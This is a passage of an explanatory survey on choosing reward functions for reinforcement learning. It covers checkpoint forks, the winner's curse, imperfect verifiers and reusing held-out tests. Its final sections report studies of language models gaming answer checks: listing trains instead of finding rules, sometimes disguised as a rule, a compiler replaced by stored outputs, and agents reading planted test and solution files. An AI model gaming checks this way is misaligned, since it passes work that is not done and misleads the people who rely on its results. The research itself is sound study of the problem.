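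If one reward wins from the first trustworthy checkpoint onwards, the designer trains on it throughout. If an early winner later loses consistently to another reward, the designer uses a two-stage schedule, training on the early winner first and then on the other reward. If the ranking stays unclear, the designer does not switch and uses a conservative default.

The total number of update steps is the number of checkpoints times the number of candidate rewards times the length of each fork. Four checkpoints, three rewards and forks of 400 update steps take 4,800 update steps, and each repeat takes another 4,800.

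### What happened on FrankaCabinet

The main test was FrankaCabinet, in which a simulated robot arm must open a cabinet drawer. The reward pool contained a dense reward meant for early training, a task-faithful reward closer to the real goal, and an alternative for late training.

At checkpoint 500, no fork length gave a trustworthy ranking. At checkpoint 1000, forks of 200 and 400 steps ranked the same reward first every time. But at checkpoint 1500, forks of 100 steps always ranked one reward first and forks of 400 steps always ranked another first, and both results passed the reliability test. Short forks can therefore lead to the early-commitment mistake consistently, so high agreement among them doesn't rule it out. At checkpoint 2000, no fork length passed, which fits poorly with the idea that rankings become reliable once the policy is skilled enough.

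The researchers also compared whole training schedules, with eight random seeds each:

| Schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task-faithful reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the forks | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward for a warm-up of 50, then task-faithful | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward for a warm-up of 100, then task-faithful | 0.233 | 0.089 |

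The warm-up lengths are probably in epochs, the unit Wu and colleagues use for switch times in a related test. The dense reward was useful only at the start of training, since training on it alone gave a peak success of 0.013. Extra training closed most of the gap in peak success but none of the gap in final success, so the warm-up's clearest benefit was that the policy kept more of its skill, though it still lost more than half of its peak success by the end.

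Individual seeds varied widely around these averages. With the task-faithful reward alone, peak success ranged from 0 to 0.689, and the 50-epoch warm-up beat it on five of the eight seeds. If the two schedules were equally good, a gap in peak success at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time ($p = 0.305$). In the related test, an abrupt switch at epoch 50 reached a peak of only 0.185, less than half the figure in the table.

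The best switch also came long before checkpoint 1000, where the forks first gave a reliable ranking. If the switch time and the checkpoint number use the same scale, the forks became reliable too late to find the best switch time. The experiment therefore supports using a warm-up more strongly than it supports using forks to time one.

### Other reward pools and tasks

The researchers repeated the comparison with two pools of rewards written by a language model. For each pool, they chose a schedule using three seeds and tested it on the other five. They chose the 50-epoch warm-up for the minimally filtered pool, and it reached a peak of 0.800. For the lightly curated pool they chose to train on one reward throughout, and the paper reports the result as 0.125 in one place and 0.298 in another. But over all eight seeds the warm-up did better in both pools, scoring 0.639 against 0.211 in the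 minimally filtered pool and 0.207 against 0.145 in the lightly curated one. Three seeds may have been too few to choose the right schedule for the lightly curated pool.

There is little evidence from other tasks. In a ball-balancing task, every schedule reached the maximum score, so the results couldn't show which was better. Forks also can't rank rewards if none of the copies makes progress, as in a pilot where the arm had to stack cubes and all the schedules failed, with a highest average peak of 0.0028.

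Automatic switching also did badly. Three selectors that chose rewards during training reached average peaks between 0.051 and 0.113 on FrankaCabinet, well below the peak from training on the task-faithful reward throughout. Some never switched, some switched too late, and others picked the wrong reward.

### Switching rewards during training

Other studies give stronger evidence that changing the reward can help. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, trained simulated robots to do a task while also moving smoothly and saving effort. Their reward was

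$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}.$$

A weak policy that loses reward for jerky movements may stop exploring before it learns the task. In one study, the weight $w$ on such penalties stayed at 0 until the task reward stopped improving, then rose gradually to its target. With a target of 0.25, average success on four manipulation tasks was 97.6%, compared with 62.1% when training used the full reward from the start.

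The earliest fixed switch tested, at 250,000 steps, did worse than later ones but better than having no first stage. Among later switches, the exact time made little difference. An abrupt change worked nearly as well as a gradual one. When the target was 0.75, success on the manipulation tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the schedule.

Here the task reward came first, whereas on FrankaCabinet the task-faithful reward came second. In both cases, the first stage used the reward that a weak policy could learn from more easily.

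A reward that helps early in training can do harm if it is kept. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on a video-editing agent that was rewarded for useful intermediate steps as well as for the result. After update 30, the reward for steps kept rising while the reward for results fell. The agent kept gathering evidence until it ran out of room, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut off, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained on results alone. Gradually removing the reward for steps largely fixed this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on results alone, and the gain on a fourth type was clearly larger.

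A designer who uses forks to decide whether to switch rewards should keep the current reward in one of them as a control. Otherwise a new reward will always win, even if every new reward is worse than the current one. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026), a project on teams of cooperating agents, includes this control and adopts a new shaping reward only if it beats the control on the original task reward. Training then continues from the winning fork, so that fork's progress is not wasted.

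### When no candidate is best throughout

Selection methods that look for a single best reward can fail here. A guarantee such as the ORSO regret bound of Zhang and colleagues no longer applies if no candidate has the highest total score at every stage. In the invented table, A has the higher total at all five tests, but one more test at the final success rates would put B ahead by 287 to 283, so neither reward would lead throughout.

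Second, the best option may not be in the pool. ORSO trains a separate policy for each reward, so it never uses reward B to continue training a policy that reward A has already made competent. On FrankaCabinet, switching from A to B gave a better average than either reward alone.

The designer can fix this by treating each schedule as a candidate, but the pool grows quickly. Three rewards and two possible switch times give 12 two-stage schedules, plus the three single rewards. Forks can help narrow down the rewards first, though they are less reliable at picking a winner from a large pool. With ten rewards on FrankaCabinet, RHyVE ranked the best one first only half the time but always placed it in the top three. On a simpler pole-balancing task, even the top three included the best reward only half the time. It therefore seems safer to use forks to shortlist rewards, then train the shortlisted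 rewards and schedules in full and use the held-out verifier to choose among them.

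## When does selection pick the wrong reward?

A designer who fully trains a policy on every candidate reward avoids misleading early rankings but can still choose the wrong reward. The final test may be too short or measure the wrong thing. A reward may win only because it suits the training algorithm, or because the designer has reused the same test tasks too often. Sometimes none of the candidates is good, or the test tasks differ from those the policy will face in use.

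### Too few test episodes

Suppose a designer trains policies on sixteen rewards, and every policy has a true success rate of 50%. If a policy's true rate is $p$, its score over $n$ test episodes has a standard error (its typical distance from $p$) of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If sixteen policies each have a true success rate of 50% and the designer tests each one on 20 episodes, the standard error of each score is 11.2 percentage points. The designer keeps the policy with the highest score. The highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard errors above the mean, so the winner appears to succeed 50 + 1.77 × 11.2 = 70% of the time. With 400 episodes per policy, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the winner appears to succeed 54% of the time.

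Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Each of the sixteen scores is correct on average, but the designer picked the winner because its score was high, and lucky scores are more likely to be high. The luck does not carry over to new episodes, where the winner will average 50%, so the designer needs a fresh test to find out how good it is.

If the rewards really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true success rates and $e$ the standard error of each test. On average, the winner's true lead over the average candidate is its measured lead multiplied by

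$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

The table applies this to sixteen rewards whose true success rates average 50%:

| | 20 episodes each | 400 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards equal: winner's score | 70% | 54% |
| All rewards equal: winner's true rate | 50% | 50% |
| True rates vary by 10 points: winner's score | 76% | 68% |
| True rates vary by 10 points: winner's true rate | 62% | 67% |

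In the lower half of the table, the short test overstates the result by about 15 points. Using it to choose a policy also lowers real success by about 5 points, because the chosen policy is often worse.

Selection can inflate the winning reward's score without leading to a wrong choice. If all the candidate rewards are equally good, the designer reports too high a score, but no other choice would have been better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, points out that someone who only wants the best option needs to identify it, not estimate its value. A designer can therefore reasonably use most of the test episodes to choose a reward and save some to measure the winner.

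Selection is more likely to pick the wrong reward when there is one good reward among many mediocre ones. Suppose one policy's true success rate is 60% and another's is 50%. With 20 test episodes each, the selection error (the probability of choosing the worse policy) is about 26%. If there are fifteen policies with a 50% success rate, the better policy is chosen only about 23% of the time, because at least one of the others usually does well by chance. Running 400 episodes per policy raises that to more than 97%.

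Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and they compared scores on a small test with scores on a large one. With 16 test questions, the winning rewrite's true lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. When they scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection, the average bias disappeared, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

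Testing every policy on the same tasks can reduce the noise without adding episodes, because only the tasks on which two policies differ affect the comparison. Suppose two policies each succeed about half the time. If the designer tests them on separate sets of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7.1 points. If both attempt the same 100 tasks and get different results on only 10 of them, it falls to 3.2 points.

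Running more test episodes measures one trained policy more precisely, but that policy may have come from a lucky training run, as happened with some random seeds on FrankaCabinet. The designer should therefore repeat the training for the leading candidate rewards as well as the tests.

### A verifier that measures the wrong thing

A fresh test with the same verifier removes the effect of luck but repeats any systematic error in the verifier. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts well on randomly collected data, and the analyst fits and evaluates it on separate data. The treatment with the best predicted outcome still achieves nothing, because choosing it moves the analyst away from the cases where the model was accurate.

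Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what an imperfect verifier costs in a simple case. Let $G$ be a candidate's true value and $P$ its verifier score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is the part of the true value that the verifier misses. The designer picks the candidate with the highest $P$. Since $Z$ is independent of $P$, a high score says nothing about it, and the winner's $Z$ averages zero. This leaves

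$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{winner}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max P].$$

Suppose $\rho = 0.5$ and there are 100 candidates. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 standard deviations as the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws. By symmetry, the highest is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's true value is 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25 on average. A perfect verifier achieves about the same, 1.27, with only six candidates, so the designer has trained 94 extra policies to make up for the imperfect verifier.

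Reddy and Karmakar also derive an approximation, which holds only for very large pools, that matching a perfect choice among $N$ candidates takes $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates. For six candidates it gives $6^4$ = 1,296, whereas the exact calculation gives roughly 100. In their simulations with 4 to 16 candidates, the approximation overstated the number by a factor of 8 to 24, while the exact calculation was accurate to within 3.4%.

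Under this formula, a weak verifier makes selection inefficient but never harmful. A real verifier can make selection harmful if it consistently overrates features that some candidates have. Reddy and Karmakar tested this on short computer programs. Their verifier had learned to score programs from surface features, such as which instructions appeared together, without running them. A program's true value was the share of test cases it passed.

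In a small programming language, a randomly chosen program scored 0.079. The true score of the verifier's choice rose as the pool grew to about 512 candidates, then fell to 0.104 at 2,048. Choosing programs by running them reached 0.831. A larger pool contains more programs that the verifier badly overrates, so the verifier is more likely to choose one.

The result was milder in a richer language, where the verifier's choices stopped improving as the candidate pool grew but did not clearly get worse. Its correlation with the truth was about 0.50, but with 4,096 candidates its choices had only 0.32 of the value of the best ones available. A stronger verifier (correlation about 0.77) kept finding better programs as the pool grew, but it too fell further behind a perfect choice.

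The formula can also be too pessimistic. When language models judged real code without running it, their scores correlated only about 0.12 with the test results, yet their choices among 32 programs had 0.74 of the value of the best ones. This figure probably overstates the judges' skill, because it compares raw values and many of the programs were correct. But ordinary correlation is also the wrong measure here, because it depends on how closely the scores and results fit a straight line, while selection depends only on the order of the scores. A prediction based on rank correlation had a median error of about 4% on the judges' results. On the synthetic programs, where the verifier's errors followed particular features, the error was still about 14 points.

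Candidate pools of rewards are usually much smaller than 4,096, so selection alone will probably exploit a verifier less than it did in these experiments. Even so, improving the verifier is often a better use of compute than adding candidates. Running more test episodes reduces noise, but it can't raise the verifier's correlation above its noise-free level.

A learned verifier can be improved by checking whether the candidates it scores highest are correct and retraining it on the results. In the small language, 150 such checks helped more than 1,500 checks of random programs did. The advantage disappeared on real code, and Reddy and Karmakar do not know why. A further test ruled out their suspicion that the verifier was too weak to learn from its highest-scoring candidates. A designer should therefore audit a retrained verifier before relying on it.

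### A reward that suits only one learner

Even a perfect verifier evaluates policies, which depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Booth and colleagues tested how well a ranking of rewards carries over from one algorithm to another. They used the food-and-water gridworld from their study of experts, where a reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each of 5,196 such rewards, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action, and counted the steps during training on which the agents were not hungry.

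They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. For other algorithms, which take longer to train, they compared 107 rewards that experts had written. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed, with 0 for unrelated:

| What changed | Number of rewards | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
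| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| Algorithm, A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |

With a $\tau$ of 0.07, a reward that beats another at the first discount factor also beats it at the second only about 54% of the time. The best reward differed in five of the six comparisons between algorithms. In the sixth, PPO and A2C both did best with the plain task reward.

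Some rewards worked well with one learning algorithm and failed almost completely with another. One reward produced agents that were fed on 232,055 of a million training steps with DDQN but only 107 with A2C. When the researchers repeated this test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap shrank by nearly half. The drop is another case of the winner's curse, since they had picked this reward for its extreme difference. The gap is still large enough that a designer who selected the reward with DDQN and then switched to A2C would lose most of the reward's benefit.

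The near-zero correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Averages over ten agents are noisy, and noise makes two rankings look less related than they are. The score also counts steps throughout training, so a reward that leads to slow learning scores worse even if the final policy is good. All the evidence comes from one small gridworld.

The study of 30 experts suggests that people tune rewards to their own set-up. Each expert had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The researchers replaced the experts' own algorithms with the standard ones for this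 test, so the result shows that the experts' choices transferred poorly, not that they were bad choices for the algorithms the experts had used.

The designer should therefore treat a reward and its training set-up as one candidate, and repeat the selection after changing the algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The statement of the task then stays fixed when the training reward changes. A designer who wants to publish a reward for others to use should first test it with several algorithms.

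### Using the same test tasks repeatedly

The winner's curse calculation assumes that the designer fixed all sixteen rewards before testing. In practice, designers look at the scores, revise the best reward and test again. If they reuse the same tasks, each revision can build on whatever happened to work on those tasks. The score keeps rising while performance on new tasks does not. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes this problem, called adaptive overfitting, in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see each one's score on the same hidden data.

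*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, demonstrates the effect on pure noise. The researchers generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and gave each point a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on fresh data. Their simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the labels in the training data, kept those whose correlation also held up in the held-out data, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets but about 50% on fresh data. Each attribute that passed the held-out check had correlated with the held-out labels by chance, and combining these chance correlations inflated the held-out score.

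For a fixed list of candidates, the number of test tasks needed for accurate scores grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If an analyst can see exact scores and choose the next candidate accordingly, it can grow in direct proportion. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a way to avoid most of this cost, which they call a reusable holdout. The designer never sees the held-out tasks or their exact scores. A program called Thresholdout answers each query instead:

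1. It compares the policy's success on the training tasks with its success on the held-out tasks.
2. If the two are within a threshold of each other, it returns the training score.
3. If they are further apart, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that the designer cannot work out the held-out score when the gap between the two scores is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 4 points, if a policy succeeds on 82% of training tasks and 80% of held-out tasks, the program will usually report 82%. The designer learns only that the policy has not overfitted much. If the scores are 85% and 62%, the program will report a number close to 62%.

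Because most answers reveal so little, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of held-out tasks, as long as the number of large gaps grows no faster than about the square of the number of tasks. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment on noise with Thresholdout, the inflated accuracy disappeared. However, their proof doesn't cover that result, because they had Thresholdout add less noise than the proof requires.

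Thresholdout's threshold is a serious limitation for choosing rewards. If two policies each have a training score within 4 points of their held-out score, Thresholdout returns only the training scores, and the designer can't tell from them which policy is better on held-out tasks. Thresholdout is better at warning a designer about overfitting than at choosing between close candidates.

A simpler option is to limit how much the designer learns from each test. If each test reveals only whether a new policy beat the current one, twenty rounds produce at most $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one final policy. With 1,000 held-out tasks, the probability that any one policy chosen in advance scores more than 10 points too high is at most $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. Summed over all the sequences, the probability that the final policy's score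 is that misleading is at most about 0.2%, even after the designer has used the same tasks twenty times.

Adaptive overfitting is much more common in some settings than in others. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for ways to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the agent cut the prediction error on six known models from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which it never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. In Hu and Tang's loops, which reused the same questions for many rounds, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised AI research agents' medal rate in machine-learning competitions by 9 to 13 percentage points.

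However, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found only small gaps between validation and test results over 200 rounds of tuning algorithms and their settings, which it attributes partly to a limited search space. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explores whether compression explains why AI research agents often overfit so little, an idea close to the argument about short answers above. The danger seems greatest when the test set is small and the search can write almost anything, as when a language model writes reward code.

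Avoiding overfitting also doesn't guarantee a better choice. In Hu and Tang's study, larger question sets made the reported scores more accurate on both main tasks but improved the final instructions on only one. Stricter rules for accepting a change worked no better than keeping whichever version scored higher.

A simulator that draws new starting positions for every test avoids the problem. Designers who rely on a fixed set of programming problems or questions can keep a second set and use it only once, to measure the final result.

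### No sound candidate, or the wrong test tasks

Selection always picks a reward, even when every candidate is bad. If all the candidates in the corridor example overreward entering the checkpoint, every agent loops and every goal check returns 0. A designer who looks only at the ranking will still keep one of them. To prevent this, the designer can set a minimum score in advance and include a baseline, such as the policy before training or a policy trained on the task reward alone.

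If the test tasks are too easy, a bad reward can score well and its failure can go unnoticed. For example, the entry bonus would pass the goal check if the goal were three cells past the checkpoint, but it would fail in the original, longer corridor.

Experts make the same mistake. In the food-and-water gridworld, 83% of Booth and colleagues' participants submitted a reward that was valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% submitted one that was still valid when they were in opposite corners. One reward gave the agent 0.5 for each step it was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for each step it was neither. When the food was far from the water, the agent could maximize this reward by staying by the water and remaining hungry.

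*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards for a small language model that carries out multi-step computer tasks. All four rewarded success, as checked by a program. One added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, another added a small bonus for using less time, and the last added both. The researchers trained the model on each reward for 1,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested it with 100 runs on held-out tasks of the same ten kinds but with different details.

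| Reward | Best checkpoint | Held-out success there | Held-out success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 200 | 88% | 83% |
| With bonus for fewer rounds | 400 | 90% | 75% |
| With bonus for less time | 300 | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 200 | 87% | 79% |

Success on held-out tasks fell for every reward, while success on the training tasks stayed high. Normann and colleagues conclude that the policies overfitted. The bonus for fewer rounds may have made this worse by encouraging the model to try familiar solutions before looking at the evidence. A designer who watched only training success would have had no reason to stop early.

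But many of the differences in the table are within sampling error. At the best checkpoints, the scores for the four rewards span only 3 points, while four equally good policies with 100 test runs each would typically span more than 6. Two rewards tied at 90%, and the researchers chose the bonus for less time because it led by 92% to 90%, or two runs in a hundred, when the model had more rounds to finish.

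The drops from the best checkpoint to the last are also partly due to chance. Each best score is the highest of ten, which on average lies about 1.54 standard errors above the mean. A policy whose true success rate never changed would therefore appear to drop by about 5 points. The drops of 5 points with the success-only reward and 3 points with the time bonus are no larger than this. The 15-point drop with the bonus for fewer rounds is much harder to explain by chance.

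At step 1,000, a checkpoint nobody chose for its score, the four rewards' success rates range from 75% to 87%. If the rewards were equally good, differences at least this large would arise about 16% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the rewards are grouped by whether they include the bonus for fewer rounds. The success rate is 77% with the bonus and 85% without it, a gap that chance would produce about 4% of the time. This calculation covers only the noise in the tests, and the comparison appears to rest on one training run per reward. So the experiment gives some reason to avoid the bonus, but it does not show which of the two rewards without it is better.

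Before this training, the model had succeeded in 76% of 300 held-out runs. The best checkpoint from each of the four rewards beat that by more than the expected 5-point exaggeration, so the pool was still useful. But choosing among the rewards could not prevent overfitting, because all four depended only on results on the training tasks. Stopping early helped, and a wider range of training tasks might have helped more.

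The held-out tasks in this experiment were the same kinds as the training tasks, with different details, so they didn't test how a policy would do on a new kind of task. A designer who expects the policy to face new kinds of task in use can leave some kinds out of training entirely and test on those. Scoring each kind separately also helps, because a policy that always fails on one of ten equally common kinds and always succeeds on the others still has an average success rate of 90%.

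## How do language models exploit programs that check their answers?

In the computer tasks that Normann and colleagues used, a program could decide whether the model had succeeded. RLVR trains language models on many such tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, rewarding the responses that an automatic check accepts. *Checking the Checkers* divides these checks into three groups: some compare a final answer with a stored one, some execute the response (for example, by running a program against a set of tests), and some use another language model as a judge.

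Programs that check answers can have bugs, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that training can make a model habitually give the wrong answers those bugs let through. Yet these checks look more reliable than a hand-written shaping reward, and researchers often treat them as exact.

### Incomplete checks and interference

A model can exploit a checking program by submitting a result that passes only because the check is incomplete, or by interfering with the environment in which the check runs.

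Incomplete checks are hard to avoid because tests can reveal errors but can rarely prove that there are none. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives the example of a model that must say whether a piece of code is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the code fails, and a test can confirm the failure. If it answers "correct", the reward program can only run the tests it has, so it rewards that answer even when the code has a bug that those tests miss.

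An agent with access to a computer may interfere with what surrounds the check, either by changing something that the grading relies on or by finding the answers instead of working them out. It can then pass with a wrong result, or with a correct one that isn't evidence of its ability.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of 731 tasks in which agents change real software, and found two ways to pass without submitting a correct solution. In one task, the tests covered only how a new storage component handled errors, so a component that stored nothing would pass. In other tasks, agents passed because of changes they had made outside the code they submitted. The researchers repaired or retired 480 tasks, but only 34 of them mainly because the tests were insufficient. Far more had faults that could make correct work fail.

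These exploits also need different remedies. Dan and colleagues now grade every submission on a clean copy of the machine, so changes outside the submission have no effect. But the empty storage component still passes on a clean machine.

### Listing the trains instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies incomplete checks using a task about trains. Models were given descriptions of trains and their cars, and told which trains go east and which go west. They had to write a rule in formal logic that separates the two groups. The prompt asked for a rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes.

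In the paper's smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a model can also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". A verifier that checks whether each train gets the right label accepts this answer, even though it only repeats the question.

The researchers catch such answers by renaming the trains and cars in the task and leaving the model's answer unchanged. For example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but t1 still has a red car and goes east.

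| Answer | Original names | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | passes | passes |
| train0 goes east, train1 goes west | passes | fails |

The list fails because it mentions trains that no longer exist and says nothing about t1. More formally, let $B$ be the facts about the trains, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the eastbound and westbound examples. The verifier $V(H; B, E^+, E^-)$ returns 1 if the facts and the answer $H$ together imply that every train in $E^+$ goes east and that no train in $E^-$ does. If $\Phi$ is the renaming, the answer is a shortcut when

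$$V(H; B, E^+, E^-) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad V(H; \Phi B, \Phi E^+, \Phi E^-) = 0.$$

Helff and colleagues call this isomorphic perturbation testing because the two versions of the task have the same structure. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose internals and reasoning are hidden.

Some models wrote the list openly. Others wrote something that looks like a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1, or car1_1, or car2_1", and so on through the cars of the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may be pushing models to conceal the exploit. A model might also write this way because it has learned to follow the requested format, since the prompt asks for a rule.

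### Which models took the shortcut

The researchers tested each model once on 1,000 tasks, spread evenly over 20 difficulty levels. The models that had not gone through RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral family, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort (83 in the paper's detailed table). Across all models, the ten easier levels yielded 40 shortcuts and the ten harder ones 458.

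GPT-5-nano, a small model, accounts for about three quarters of the total. The trend with difficulty remains without it, since the detailed table shows that the other models together produced 4 shortcuts on the easier levels and 128 on the harder ones.

Whether a model was trained with RLVR does not fully predict whether it produces shortcuts. Two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR produced none, while Olmo-3.1, a related model with longer RLVR training, produced 13. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and models from different generations differ in much besides RLVR.

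They therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. They rewarded one copy using the plain label check and the other using the check with renamed trains. In both runs, they tracked the two scores, each of which had a maximum of 10.

With the label check, the label score and the score after renaming rose together until around step 250. The label score then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. With the renamed check, the gap stayed close to zero throughout, so the verifier alone can produce the shortcut. The plateau was milder than the collapse Moya and colleagues saw in their digit experiment, but the designer would still have mistaken half the run for progress.

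All this evidence comes from one kind of logic puzzle, and the training comparison used one fairly small model. Helff and colleagues leave open how far the findings apply to mathematics or other kinds of reasoning.

### What a check with the same gap selects

Suppose a designer compares policies with a held-out verifier that, like the training reward, checks only the labels. Using new trains for the comparison wouldn't help, since the model can write a new list for every task. Helff and colleagues' results on the 250 hardest tasks show what the designer would see. In the table below, the first column of figures adds the shortcuts back to the real solutions:

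| Model | Accepted by the label check | Correct after renaming | Shortcuts among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 68% | 44% | 35% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 3% | 96% |

The label check ranks the three models in the reverse of the correct order. These are finished models, not policies trained on rival rewards, but the check would score such policies the same way. The policy that exploits the gap most would be rewarded for it in both training and selection.

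The table also shows that both proper solutions and shortcuts increased with reasoning effort. On these hardest tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 8% properly at low effort, 23% at medium and 44% at high, while shortcuts rose from none of the accepted answers to 24% and then 35%. A designer who saw only the label score could not have told how much of its increase came from each.

In SpecBench, the programming benchmark with visible and hidden tests, a selection procedure did choose the exploit. Zhao and colleagues had an agent write a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a machine can run. An outer search program kept whichever version did best on the visible tests:

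| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A real compiler of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| A 2,900-line table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% |

The second version recognised each visible test program and printed the output stored for it in a table. The search program kept this version and dropped the real compiler. If the search program had used the hidden tests to choose, it would have kept the compiler, because those tests include programs that are not in the table.

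Such blatant exploits were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, which combined several features in a single query. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, so their figures include much work that was merely incomplete. The distinction hardly matters for choosing a reward function, since the designer wants to reject both exploits and incomplete work.

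The largest gaps, measured at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program. Better visible tests do not replace tests the agent never sees. When the researchers tried to close the gaps by adding combined tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

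A held-out verifier can also share the other kind of gap if it runs on the machine the agent has just used. This gap is easier to close, because running the verifier on a clean machine avoids the agent's changes even if the designer doesn't know what they were.

### Planted loopholes

To measure how often agents exploit their surroundings, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text-based games and had software record every use. The loopholes included a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. Researchers previously read transcripts or had a language model read them, but these methods are slow or unreliable.

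The twelve models tested used a loophole in 17.2% of their series of games, averaged over four kinds of loophole. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and it mostly rose as the games got harder. It also depended heavily on the kind of loophole, as GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of cases. When models kept their memory from one game to the next, a model that had used a loophole almost always did so again.

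Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took the idea to 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. They placed each task's solution and tests in a folder the agent could reach, then varied what they told the agent. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened or used the planted files:

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
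|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is the most realistic, because a designer can ask for honest work but can't name a loophole nobody has noticed. For four of the five models, the general request roughly halved the rate. A warning that the environment might leak information, without saying where, lowered the rate further to between 2% and 6%. For Gemini, the rate was still 52.3% with that warning, and even the ban on reading the folder did not bring it near zero.

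The first column is harder to interpret because the note in the folder explained what the files were for but, as printed, doesn't forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. Calling that reward hacking seems harsh, although reading the tests would still spoil a comparison between policies. However, the software records only the use of planted loopholes, so all the rates are lower bounds on total exploitation.

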